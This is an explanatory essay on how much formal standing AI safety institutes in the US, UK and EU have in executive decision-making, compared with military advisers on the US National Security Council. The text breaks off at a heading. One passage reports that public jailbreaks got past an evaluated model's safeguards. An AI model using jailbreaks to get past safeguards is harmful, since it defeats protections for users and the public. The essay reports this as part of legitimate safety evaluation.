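# The formal standing of AI safety institutes in executive decision-making

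## What AI safety institutes do and how executives reach decisions

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and failures and reports what it finds, usually without power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Others followed, and a year later the US government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. An institute has formal standing to the extent that a law or standing order entitles it to take part in executive decisions or be heard before leaders make them. The American and British institutes have very little formal standing. Both are parts of ministries, some levels below the people who decide what the government will do about an AI model, and they normally report to those people through their superiors in the ministry.

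### What the institutes test and what they may do

An institute's main work is model evaluation, which is structured testing of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. To measure ability, testers set the model tasks in a field where misuse would be serious, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in software. They compare its scores with those of earlier models or human experts. To measure safeguards, they try to trick the model into answering requests it should refuse, which is known as jailbreaking. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be harder to misuse than a moderately capable one with weak safeguards.

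Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) describes two early evaluations by the US AI Safety Institute. In November 2024 the institute published its evaluation of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute tested the model on biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development, tested the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models. The new version had improved in every area, and publicly available jailbreaks got past its safeguards. On December 18 the institute published its evaluation of OpenAI's o1, thirteen days after OpenAI had released the full model. The model was ahead of the comparison models in some areas and behind them in others.

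Evaluations can also track a whole class of models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. It found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

These numbers do not forecast harm. A minister who sees a high score on a hacking test still needs other sources to judge how many attackers will use the model and how fast hospitals can repair their systems. Testing methods are also unsettled, especially for AI agents, which carry out long tasks without human prompting. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, gives the example of an agent that books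 a flight. A test that checks only the final booking will miss a serious mistake that the agent made on the way. The reliability of a result therefore depends on how the testers got it, and a one-page summary for a cabinet member may leave that out.

In most countries, an institute that wants to test a closed model before its release has to ask the developer for access. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine major new models before and after their public release. Several other developers have since signed similar agreements, which NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes as voluntary. Companies that don't sign have no obligation to the institute. Institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement, and NIST reports that the US center evaluated one, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026.

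Institutes publish some of their findings and send others to the developer, which may fix a flaw and record it in the model card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI, the US center. Institutes also write guidance on testing and help other agencies check AI systems before buying them. Occasionally they brief a leader directly. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that UK AISI did so in a letter, which the British prime minister quoted to a parliamentary committee in November 2026.

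All of this work is advisory, and neither the US center nor UK AISI can delay a release or order a fix. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the US center.

### The US center, UK AISI and the EU AI Office

The US center belongs to NIST, the federal standards agency within the Commerce Department. The department announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026, after President Trump had taken to calling AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). No statute sets out its tasks, which is why a secretary could redefine them by announcement. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards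 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessing foreign models, and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Its one leading role across government is chairing a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks, which by May 2026 had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce does research and joint testing but does not set policy.

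Published figures for the center's funding differ because some include a loan. Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts its funding for the year at about $15 million. The extra $5 million is half of a loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology, which the center is spreading over two years. The loan probably also explains most of the gap between two comparisons with Britain. The Associated Press puts the $10 million appropriation at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times the center's funding, which fits the $15 million figure better. Because the loan will end, $10 million is the safer guide to what the center can count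 on. A bill before Congress would write the center into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no legal existence of its own. The government founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025 to stress national security and crime. In its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, has access agreements with the major developers and employs over 100 technical staff. Transformer estimates that it has more than three times as many staff as the US center. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025) planned £60 million a year from then until 2029/30 to maintain current operations. The October 2026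 Budget added £120 million (Professional Security, *Budget comments*), twice the planned annual amount.

The European AI Office both tests models and enforces the law on them. The European Commission established it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), and its powers come from the EU's AI Act. It is part of the Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology and works under that directorate-general's annual management plan, as the National Law Review notes, so headcount is a better guide to its size than any budget line. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit, as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan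 (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower count of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. At the end of July 2026 the Commission announced 38 additional people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The Office's work extends beyond safety, and several of the six units listed in the European Commission's *European AI Office* exist to promote AI research and adoption.

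Since August 2, 2026, developers of general-purpose models have had to answer the Office's questions. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. These powers over companies do not give the Office's testers a vote in the Commission's decisions, which the commissioners make collectively.

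### How executives decide

In a presidential system, one person holds the executive power. The US Constitution lets the president demand written opinions from the heads of departments but does not require the president to follow them or put anything to a vote. Many statutes give powers to a particular secretary, such as the Commerce Secretary's power over exports. But the president can dismiss the secretary, so the White House may make a decision that legally belongs to a department.

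In a cabinet system such as Britain's, ministers make decisions collectively. They argue in private, and once the cabinet has settled a matter, each of them must defend the decision in public or resign. Committees of ministers settle most business on the full cabinet's behalf. The prime minister decides which committees exist and who belongs to them. In November 2026, Andy Burnham used that power to create an AI Cabinet Committee, which he chairs. The Prime Minister's Office announced it in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Ministers make the decisions in such committees, while officials write the papers and may attend when the chair invites them.

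Many governments handle their most serious questions in a security council, where the head of government and senior ministers consider national security. Britain's is a cabinet committee. The US National Security Council (NSC) advises the president, who chairs it, and has its own White House staff under the national security adviser. Questions usually reach it in stages. Officials from the interested agencies draft the options, and a committee of deputy heads of departments narrows them. The Principals Committee, made up of cabinet-level officials, then decides the matter or sends it to the president. By that last stage, few options remain and the facts are mostly settled, so an agency that was absent from the early drafting has lost much of its chance to affect the outcome.

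American decisions on AI have not followed this route. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* reviews the June 2026 executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum, and finds that the order gives the NSC no role. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly did much of the drafting. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the signals-intelligence service, determines which models are "covered frontier models" subject to the government's testing framework. NIST, the US center's parent, is only one of the parties consulted on the framework and on the classified benchmark used for that determination. The Treasury, which had done little on AI policy six months earlier, received a leading role. Horizon writes that power in the White House is "somewhat informal and can shift quickly", and it shifted again in October, when Trump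 created a Super Intelligence Force that reports directly to him and his chief of staff. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names four leaders, none of them from the testing center: the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

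Rank matters as well as organization. Political appointees owe their posts to the president or a minister and usually leave with them. Career officials are hired for competence, stay on when governments change and have some protection against political dismissal. Appointees hold nearly all the seats on the American committees described above, but career staff and specialists on short contracts have most of the technical knowledge. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the center needs people to come for "tours of duty", since they could easily earn more in industry. A specialist's finding ordinarily goes to the center's director, then to the director of NIST, then to the Commerce Secretary, and only after that to a meeting of the president's senior advisers. Anyone along the way can shorten it, soften it or decide not to pass it on.

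Personal connections can bypass the reporting chain, but such arrangements last only as long as the leader wants them. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In October 2026, the White House planned to bring three senior officials of the US center under its own managers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

The formal standing of AI safety institutes mattered less when the developer alone decided whether to release a model and an evaluation was one of the things it considered. In 2026 the US government began to make such decisions itself. It used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer found that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had only a marginal role in both decisions. The center appears to have tested the Anthropic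 models only days before they went offline. The question is whether the body that tested a model should have a right to attend the meetings where leaders decide what to do about it or, failing that, to give them its findings without a superior's permission.

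## The different rights that formal standing can include

A government can give an AI safety institute at least ten different rights, including a place in meetings and direct access to the leader. Governments grant these rights separately, so an institute may have a permanent place on a council but no say in what the council discusses. Something is a right rather than a habit if refusing it would break a rule. The type of rule also matters, because a leader can rewrite a standing order alone, while changing a statute requires the legislature.

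### Rights inside the meeting

A member with a vote helps to make the council's decisions, so the value of a vote depends on whether the council can decide anything. The U.S. National Security Council (NSC) only advises the president, and under *Title 50* of the U.S. Code it does so "consistent with the direction of the President". Membership guarantees a place when the council meets, but the statute sets no minimum number of meetings, and the president can add other members or settle a matter outside the council.

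Attendance by right lets a body be present without an invitation, usually with permission to speak but no vote. The EU's AI Act gives this right to the European AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 65*, the Office attends meetings of the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where one representative of each member state votes. American law has a similar arrangement for a technical office, the Office of Financial Research, whose director is a non-voting member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators under the Treasury Secretary. Congress created both bodies after the 2008 financial crisis, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Under the statute, as printed by Justia, non-voting members may not be excluded from the council's meetings and deliberations unless the chair excludes them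 after a vote of the member agencies.

When officials attend by invitation, the leader decides whether to include them, and some invitations are broader than others. According to the White House, during President Trump's first term the president's chief of staff was invited to every NSC meeting, while the attorney general was invited only to meetings on the attorney general's own responsibilities. An open invitation works much like a right until the leader withdraws it. Title 50 also names several officials, including the National Cyber Director, whom the president "may" ask to attend. The president may ask any other officer too, so the list shows whom Congress expected to attend but does not require the president to invite them.

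A statutory adviser is an official whom a law names as an adviser to a leader or council, but not as a member. The title gives its holder a claim to be the person the leader consults on a subject, but not always a right to attend meetings. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, describes the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officer, as statutory advisers with non-voting seats on the NSC. Yet Title 50 lets the president decide whether to invite either of them to meetings.

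The power to put items on the agenda determines whether a council considers a subject at all, and often when. A body that can attend meetings but cannot add items has to wait for someone else to raise its subject. The AI Office has no vote on the Board, but it has a large share of the power over the agenda. It prepares the agenda, which must fit the Board's legal tasks and rules of procedure, and convenes meetings when the chair asks for one.

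### Rights to be heard from outside

An independent channel is a right to send findings to the head of government or a council without clearance, the review and approval that superiors normally give a report before it leaves the ministry. The leader can still ignore the findings.

The EU has built a channel of this type at a lower level. A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can prepare a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose AI model on their own initiative, for example when they suspect that it poses a concrete risk across the EU. More than half the panel (at least 31 members) must support the alert. The AI Office can ask for more information, and it has two weeks to process the alert once it is complete. It can then investigate the developer or close the alert.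 The AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers after an alert. The panel can therefore ensure that the enforcement office receives a warning, but it has no equivalent right to reach the commissioners who lead the EU's executive.

A right to have dissent passed on requires a person who presents the advice of several people, or of a subordinate body, to report their disagreement as well. American service chiefs have such a right. If an institute inside a ministry had it, the minister could argue against the institute's finding in front of the prime minister but could not leave it out. The minister would still speak first and choose what to emphasize.

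A right to publish lets a body inform legislators, companies and the public without needing approval. In practice the right needs exceptions, because a full account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. Whoever applies the exceptions can delay or trim a report almost as a superior could. The scientific panel's secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless publishing them would disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or "strategic interests of the Union". The AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, jointly runs the secretariat.

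A duty to respond obliges the recipient to answer advice, usually in public and by a deadline. The recipient is still free to decide, but has to take a position that others can later check. For example, if the scientific panel asks the AI Office to obtain information from a developer and the Office finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate, it must tell the panel why. But the regulation doesn't require the Office to give reasons when it closes an alert about a dangerous model.

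### Protection from removal

All of these rights are weaker if the leader can dismiss the person who uses them. Protection from removal normally combines a fixed term with a short list of grounds for dismissal. Members of the EU panel serve for two years, and the Commission may dismiss those who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. Their terms are renewable, so a member who wants another term still has a reason not to displease the Commission.

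In the United States, Congress now has much less room to give this protection. In 2025 President Trump removed two members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which analyzes the executive branch's actions and advises the president and Congress. A lower court found the removals unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling while it considered the case (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The board's statute did not restrict removal, and the judges held that courts may infer a restriction only for bodies that judge cases, not for advisory bodies like this one.

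A year later, the Supreme Court struck down an explicit protection, a law that let the president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law against private parties, such as by issuing rules or suing them, and that the president must be able to dismiss those in charge. An institute that only tests and advises does none of this, so it is arguable whether the same reasoning applies to it. But the Court also overruled the 1935 precedent on which such protection had rested. It left open what happens to officials appointed by a department head, who could include the director of a testing center. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court has never questioned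 general procedural rules for how agencies do their work. Congress may therefore face less legal risk if it requires an agency to publish or answer findings than if it protects the person who wrote them.

### Rights on paper and influence in practice

People without formal rights can have great influence. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains this by separating formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Its mathematical model has a leader and one subordinate who must choose among projects. Neither initially knows what the projects would bring. With some effort, the leader finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

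An informed leader picks the project she prefers, whatever the subordinate recommends. An uninformed leader accepts an informed subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly could be much worse. If the leader is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate's recommendation decides the outcome with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a minister is informed on one AI question in five and the institute on nine in ten. The institute has real authority in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases, although the minister could overrule it in all of them. In the model, a leader with too much to do, or too little time before a decision, loses real authority to subordinates. Both conditions are common when a developer is about to release an AI model.

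Aghion and Tirole's model is theoretical, and they did not measure any government. It assumes that the leader loses nothing by accepting the subordinate's preferred project and that there are no rival advisers. A minister who distrusts an institute can turn to an intelligence agency or the developer, which lowers the 72% figure.

In the same model, a subordinate may have reason to stay silent. Let β be the share of its best possible outcome that the subordinate can expect when the leader chooses. Helping the leader investigate makes her more likely to choose for herself, so the subordinate gains from helping only if β is greater than *e*. An institute that knows a great deal and expects its minister to choose badly does better, from its own point of view, to withhold information and hope the minister approves its recommendation without examining it. An agent with the right to decide does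 not face this problem, since the leader cannot overrule it. This supports an independent channel less than it first appears to, because a channel lets an institute speak to the leader but not decide.

Research on regulators has measured a related gap between independence in law and in practice. Fabrizio Gilardi scored the founding laws of regulatory agencies from 0 to 1 for the independence they grant. The score covers the terms on which agency heads serve, the agency's formal relations with politicians, its control over money and staff, and its regulatory powers. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) report median scores below 0.3 in Germany and Austria and above 0.6 in Ireland and Italy. Energy, telecommunications and finance regulators generally had more legal independence than food safety and environmental regulators. Gilardi and Maggetti concede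 that the scoring is "to some extent arbitrary".

Martino Maggetti then scored 16 regulators on their actual independence from politicians, using signs such as how often people moved between politics and the agency, how much politicians influenced its budget, and whether they made partisan appointments. The regulators' legal independence scores explained only 5% of the variation in their actual independence. Germany's finance regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and the Dutch telecommunications regulator was less so. Maggetti's earlier paper, *De facto independence after delegation* (2007), used fuzzy-set analysis, which scores how fully each case meets a condition, and found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence.

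Legal rights may still make a difference. With only 16 cases, the estimate is very imprecise, and the data fit a strong relation about as well as they fit none. Nearly all of these agencies also had a middling or high legal score, so the comparison cannot show what happens when a body with no rights acquires some. Legal independence did seem to help in combination with several veto players, meaning political actors who must agree to a change of policy. Older agencies also tended to be more independent in practice, which is discouraging for institutes that are at most three years old. Independence can also decline. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (Rangoni and Thatcher, 2022) describes how European politicians politicized regulators after giving them powers.

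Independence is also different from standing, since politicians may leave a regulator alone by ignoring it. Gilardi and Maggetti do find that regulators with more actual independence may have more influence on new laws, especially in Switzerland, where legislators are not full-time professionals and need the agencies' information. But legislators also have reason to consult those agencies because the agencies enforce the rules, which most AI safety institutes cannot do.

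### Assessing a risk and recommending a policy

A government has to decide what an institute may talk about as well as whom it may talk to. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke sorts advisers by how they treat the available choices. A "science arbiter" answers questions that science can settle. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" sets out the options, sometimes adding new ones. An "issue advocate" tries to narrow the options, often to one. The fourth role, the "pure scientist", stays out of policy and hardly exists in real life.

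Suppose an institute finds that a new model can break into hospital computer systems and that its safeguards fail in a third of attempts. An arbiter reports those results. A broker adds that the government could allow the release, delay it for repairs, or restrict the model to approved users, and explains the likely consequences of each. An advocate urges delay. Pielke does not object to open advocacy, but he warns against "stealth" advocates, who present their preference as though science had settled it. An institute that wanted a delay would be doing this if it simply labeled the model "unsafe", because calling a one-in-three failure rate unacceptable is a judgment about how much risk the public should bear.

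Voting on a release pushes a member toward advocacy, because the member has to prefer one option. According to the Belfer Center, the NSC's advisers have no vote because this reinforces their impartial role. The Swiss Academies' guide on naturalsciences.ch describes an arbiter as answering factual questions that the decision-maker considers relevant. An institute confined to that role could not warn about a danger nobody had asked about. A right to send findings on its own initiative would let it do so without requiring it to recommend anything.

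Pielke also thinks committees are better than individuals at arbitration and brokering, because nobody knows everything relevant and everyone has biases. If that is right, a channel used only by an institute's director should also carry the staff's disagreements.

### An invented institute

A hypothetical AI Testing Office sits inside a country's industry ministry. Under its founding law, the Office's director attends and may speak at the security council whenever AI is on the agenda. The director may also write directly to the prime minister about a dangerous model, and the prime minister must reply within 30 days. The industry minister approves all publications and can dismiss the director at any time. The law contains nothing else about the Office's standing.

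| Question | Answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the director vote in the council? | No | The ministers decide |
| May the director attend without an invitation? | Yes | Only when AI is on the agenda |
| Does the director have a standing invitation to other meetings? | No | The prime minister may invite the director, or not |
| Does the law name the director as the council's adviser? | No | The council may rely on other experts |
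| Can the director put an item on the agenda? | No | The prime minister controls when AI comes up |
| Can the Office write to the prime minister without permission? | Yes | The minister cannot stop the letter |
| Must the minister pass on the Office's disagreement? | No | The minister may present only the ministry's view |
| May the Office publish without clearance? | No | The minister can hold back a report |
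| Must the prime minister answer a warning? | Yes | A private reply on day 30 is enough |
| Does the law protect the director from dismissal? | No | A warning may cost the director the job |

Now suppose the Office finds the hospital problem ten days before the model's release. The industry minister wants the release to go ahead, and the next council meeting is about a trade dispute, so the right to attend is useless that week. The director can write to the prime minister, who may lawfully answer three weeks after the model is out. The public will learn of the warning only if the minister allows it, and the minister may have replaced the director by then.

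The three yes answers are a poor measure of the Office's position. Gaining the right to put an urgent finding on the agenda would help the Office more than a vote, because it would let the Office use its right to attend. A reply deadline tied to the release date would also help.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a law makes an institute's director a full member of a security council, but the leader never convenes the council. The leader would break the law by shutting the director out of a meeting, but not by holding no meetings, unless the law also set a schedule or let members call one. The director would have formal standing in a process that the leader has abandoned. An unfilled seat, like the one Congress reserved on the NSC for the head of the White House pandemic office, is just as ineffective. Lists of members can also go out of date. A reorganization in 1953 abolished the post of Director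 for Mutual Security, but the NSC statute listed its holder as a member until 2014.

An adviser with no title who talks to the leader every morning may have more real authority than anyone in the cabinet, but has no formal standing, because nobody would break a rule by ending the conversations. Other officials also can't be sure that the adviser passes on the institute's findings accurately, or at all.

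An official who may attend and speak but cannot set the agenda has formal standing only on the subjects that others choose to raise. If the official brought up a dangerous model during a discussion of trade, the chair could rule the point out of order. Even when AI is on the agenda, few options may be left by the time ministers meet, so a right to attend the earlier drafting meetings could be more useful to an institute than a seat at the ministers' meeting.

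## How armed forces are represented in security councils

The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff normally attends and speaks at meetings of the National Security Council. The chairman cannot vote or propose subjects for discussion, and the president can withdraw the invitation at any time. No American officer has ever held a seat on the council by right of office. A separate statute gives the armed forces firmer rights. It lets the service chiefs, the uniformed heads of the Army, Navy and other services, advise the president without anyone's permission, and it requires the chairman to pass on their disagreements.

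### How the NSC statute changed

During the Second World War, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had great influence but no legal standing. They were an ad hoc group through which President Roosevelt largely ran the war, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022). In 1945 the Navy Secretary, James Forrestal, asked Ferdinand Eberstadt, a lawyer and banker, how to organize the government after the war. Eberstadt proposed a council of the president, the secretary of state, the heads of three military departments and the chairman of a resources board, with the Joint Chiefs "in attendance".

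The National Security Act of 1947 created the National Security Council but listed no military officer among its members. Legislators wanted assurances that it would be a civilian body. The secretary of defense and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force held four of the seven original seats, but they were civilian appointees, and the uniformed chiefs worked under them.

In August 1949 Congress took the three service secretaries off the council and added the vice president. The president could bring the secretaries back only with the Senate's consent. The change was part of a wider effort to put the services under the secretary of defense, who became the only council member able to speak for any of them.

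The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 gave the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a recognized place in National Security Council (NSC) meetings for the first time. Until then the chiefs had shared the role of principal military adviser, and critics complained that their joint advice was often a compromise among the services. The act gave the role to the chairman alone. Its final text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986*, 1986) lists stronger civilian authority and better military advice among its aims. The act also added a sentence to the NSC statute under which the chairman "may" attend and participate in the council's meetings, "subject to the direction of the President". The vice chairman could attend in the chairman's absence.

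Under the 1986 version of the National Security Council statute, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff could attend meetings unless the president directed otherwise. Congress rewrote the whole section in 2016. Under the current clause, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense*, the president "may designate" the chairman and other officers to attend, so the chairman now needs the president's designation.

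The change made little difference in practice, because a president could always exclude the chairman, but it matters more as a model for other laws. If a statute provided that the director of an AI safety institute "may attend" a security council, the director could attend until someone objected. If it provided instead that the president "may designate" the director, the director would have to be designated before attending.

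The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff is still a statutory adviser to the National Security Council. According to the Congressional Research Service, this designation is partly meant to keep politics out of military and intelligence advice. It comes from the law on the Joint Chiefs, which Congress has treated quite differently from the law on the council.

### What the law on the Joint Chiefs guarantees

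That law is section 151 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces. PolicyRisk's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* reproduces the current version. The Joint Chiefs have eight members: the chairman and vice chairman, the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, and the chief of the National Guard Bureau. The chairman is the principal military adviser to the president, the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the secretary of defense. The other seven are also military advisers to them, but with narrower rights.

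Before giving advice, the chairman must consult "as necessary" with the other chiefs and the combatant commanders, who lead American forces in a region or for a particular function. The 1986 act had required consultation only as the chairman considered appropriate, and Congress tightened the wording in 2016. The chairman still has discretion over how much of the discussion to report. If two chiefs voice doubts in a meeting but take no further action, the chairman may decide that the president doesn't need to hear about those doubts.

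That discretion ends when a chief submits a different opinion to the chairman, who must then present it at the same time as the chairman's own advice. Suppose the chairman favors an air campaign and the head of the Army believes it will fail without ground troops. If the Army chief gives the chairman a memo on this, the chairman can argue against it but must present both views to the president together rather than leave the memo for a later meeting.

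The duty applies only when the chairman gives advice, so a chief cannot use it to raise a subject on which the chairman has stayed silent. The chairman must also set up procedures to keep the other chiefs' opinions from unduly delaying the chairman's own. A chief who needs another week to finish an analysis may therefore miss the decision. The president does not have to read, discuss or answer a dissent.

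The chiefs have a second right, which they can use for subjects the chairman has not raised. Any chief may decide to advise the president, either council or the secretary of defense on a particular matter "after first informing" the secretary and the chairman. Neither can lawfully stop the advice, so the channel is independent. But the warning allows a secretary who dislikes the message to try to see the president first.

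The chiefs have had this right only since December 2016. The 1986 act required them to give advice when the president, the NSC or the secretary asked for it, but did not mention advice that nobody had requested. Congress repealed that provision and put the right of initiative in its place. It did so in the same defense law that rewrote the NSC statute. Congress therefore left the chairman's attendance to the president's choice while widening the chiefs' access to the president on paper. (A chief may also make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary.)

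The Joint Chiefs of Staff are not in the chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders. The U.S. Code's chapter *Joint Chiefs of Staff* bars the chairman from exercising military command over the other chiefs or any of the armed forces. The chairman is a high-ranking adviser with a large staff, so the post is more comparable to a testing institute than a commander's post is.

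### The 2017 dispute over the Principals Committee

Presidents use directives to set the membership of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level committee below the full NSC. Each new president since 1989 has issued at least one such directive. The table shows how the chairman's place changed. The entries up to 2021 follow the Congressional Research Service, and the last comes from the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum known as NSPM-1.

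| Directive | The chairman's place on the Principals Committee |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush, 1989 | Regular attendee |
| Clinton, 1993 | Regular attendee |
| George W. Bush, 2001 | Attends when the subject concerns the chairman's responsibilities and expertise |
| Obama, 2009 | Regular attendee |
| Trump, January 2017 | Same condition as in 2001 |
| Trump, April 2017 | Regular attendee |
| Biden, 2021 | Attends in an advisory capacity |
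| Trump, January 2025 | Non-voting attendee "as regular practice" |

The January 2017 directive caused a public row because it made attendance conditional for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the director of national intelligence, while giving a regular place to the president's chief strategist, Steve Bannon. Robert Gates, defense secretary under George W. Bush and Obama, called it a big mistake to keep the chairman and the director out of meetings. The White House replied that it had copied the condition from Bush's 2001 directive.

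The reply was accurate about the wording, but Bush's directive had not given a political strategist a place on the committee. The chairman remained a statutory adviser to the full NSC in January 2017, so reports that Trump had removed the military from the council were wrong. The chairman did lose a regular place on the committee that handles most of the council's work.

If a military adviser is invited only under certain conditions, someone must decide whether those conditions are met. A sanctions proposal may look like a matter for the Treasury, and if the adviser is left out for that reason, nobody may notice that the target could respond by closing a shipping lane.

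Trump reversed the arrangement on April 4, a little over two months after the first directive. The new directive restored the chairman and the intelligence director as regular attendees of the committee, added the energy secretary and the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and removed the chief strategist. A White House memorandum from 2017 lists the chairman and the intelligence director as regular attendees of the full council "as statutory advisors". Critics of the January directive could cite this legal title, but no statute required Trump to drop the condition.

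### The 2025 memorandum

NSPM-1, which Trump signed on January 20, 2025, names the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff as a non-voting adviser at the National Security Council, along with the director of national intelligence, the CIA director and the principal deputy national security adviser. The national security adviser "shall include" these four "as regular practice" but has discretion over who attends each meeting. Acceptable reasons for leaving someone out include staffing, the relevance of the person's work and the need for secrecy. The council could therefore consider a highly secret operation without the chairman, even though independent military advice might be most useful then.

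Some White House aides appear to have a firmer invitation than the chairman, whose attendance depends on being on the list. The president's counsel, a deputy counsel and two policy aides may attend any NSC meeting "unless specifically restricted".

The memorandum also reserves several procedural rights for voting attendees, including the right to propose agenda items. The national security adviser decides whether to accept proposed items at the NSC, and the relevant chair decides at each committee below it.

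Voting attendees also control whether a dispute moves up from the Principals Committee. The committee reaches consensus when every voting attendee present supports the same option or formally abstains. If they fail to agree and at least one of them formally refuses to concur, the question goes to the NSC. In a separate poll, any one voting attendee can also send the question to the NSC by saying that it needs the president's attention.

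Suppose the committee is considering a naval patrol. The defense secretary and all the other voting attendees support it and agree that the president need not be involved, but the chairman believes the ships would be too exposed. The chairman's objection does not break the consensus, and the chairman cannot refer the question to the NSC. The chairman would have to persuade a voting attendee, most obviously the defense secretary, or go to the president as principal military adviser. The memorandum does not take away the second option, which is provided by statute.

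The right of appeal covers only the minutes, not the decision itself. A voting attendee who believes the minutes misstate the committee's conclusions has three business days to complain in writing. If the complaint is not resolved, the attendee can appeal to the White House chief of staff, or a deputy the chief of staff names, whose ruling is final. The chairman cannot use this procedure, even if the minutes misstate the military advice.

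The memorandum gives non-voting advisers one general protection by requiring the NSC staff to accurately represent the views and differences of the principals "and other senior officials" to the president. It sets no procedure for an official who believes the staff has failed to do so.

The same pattern holds in the lower committees. The vice chairman is a non-voting adviser on the Deputies Committee, where the principal deputy national security adviser controls the list of attendees. Below that, policy coordination committees draft the options. NSC staff chair these committees and invite departments "where appropriate", and the Joint Chiefs have no named place on them.

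All of these rights lost some of their value in May 2025, when Trump cut back the NSC. *Trump shrinks National Security Council in major foreign policy shakeup* (Central Florida Public Media, 2025) reports that the council's influence had declined as he relied more on Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials.

### Removals since 2025 and the five-day notice

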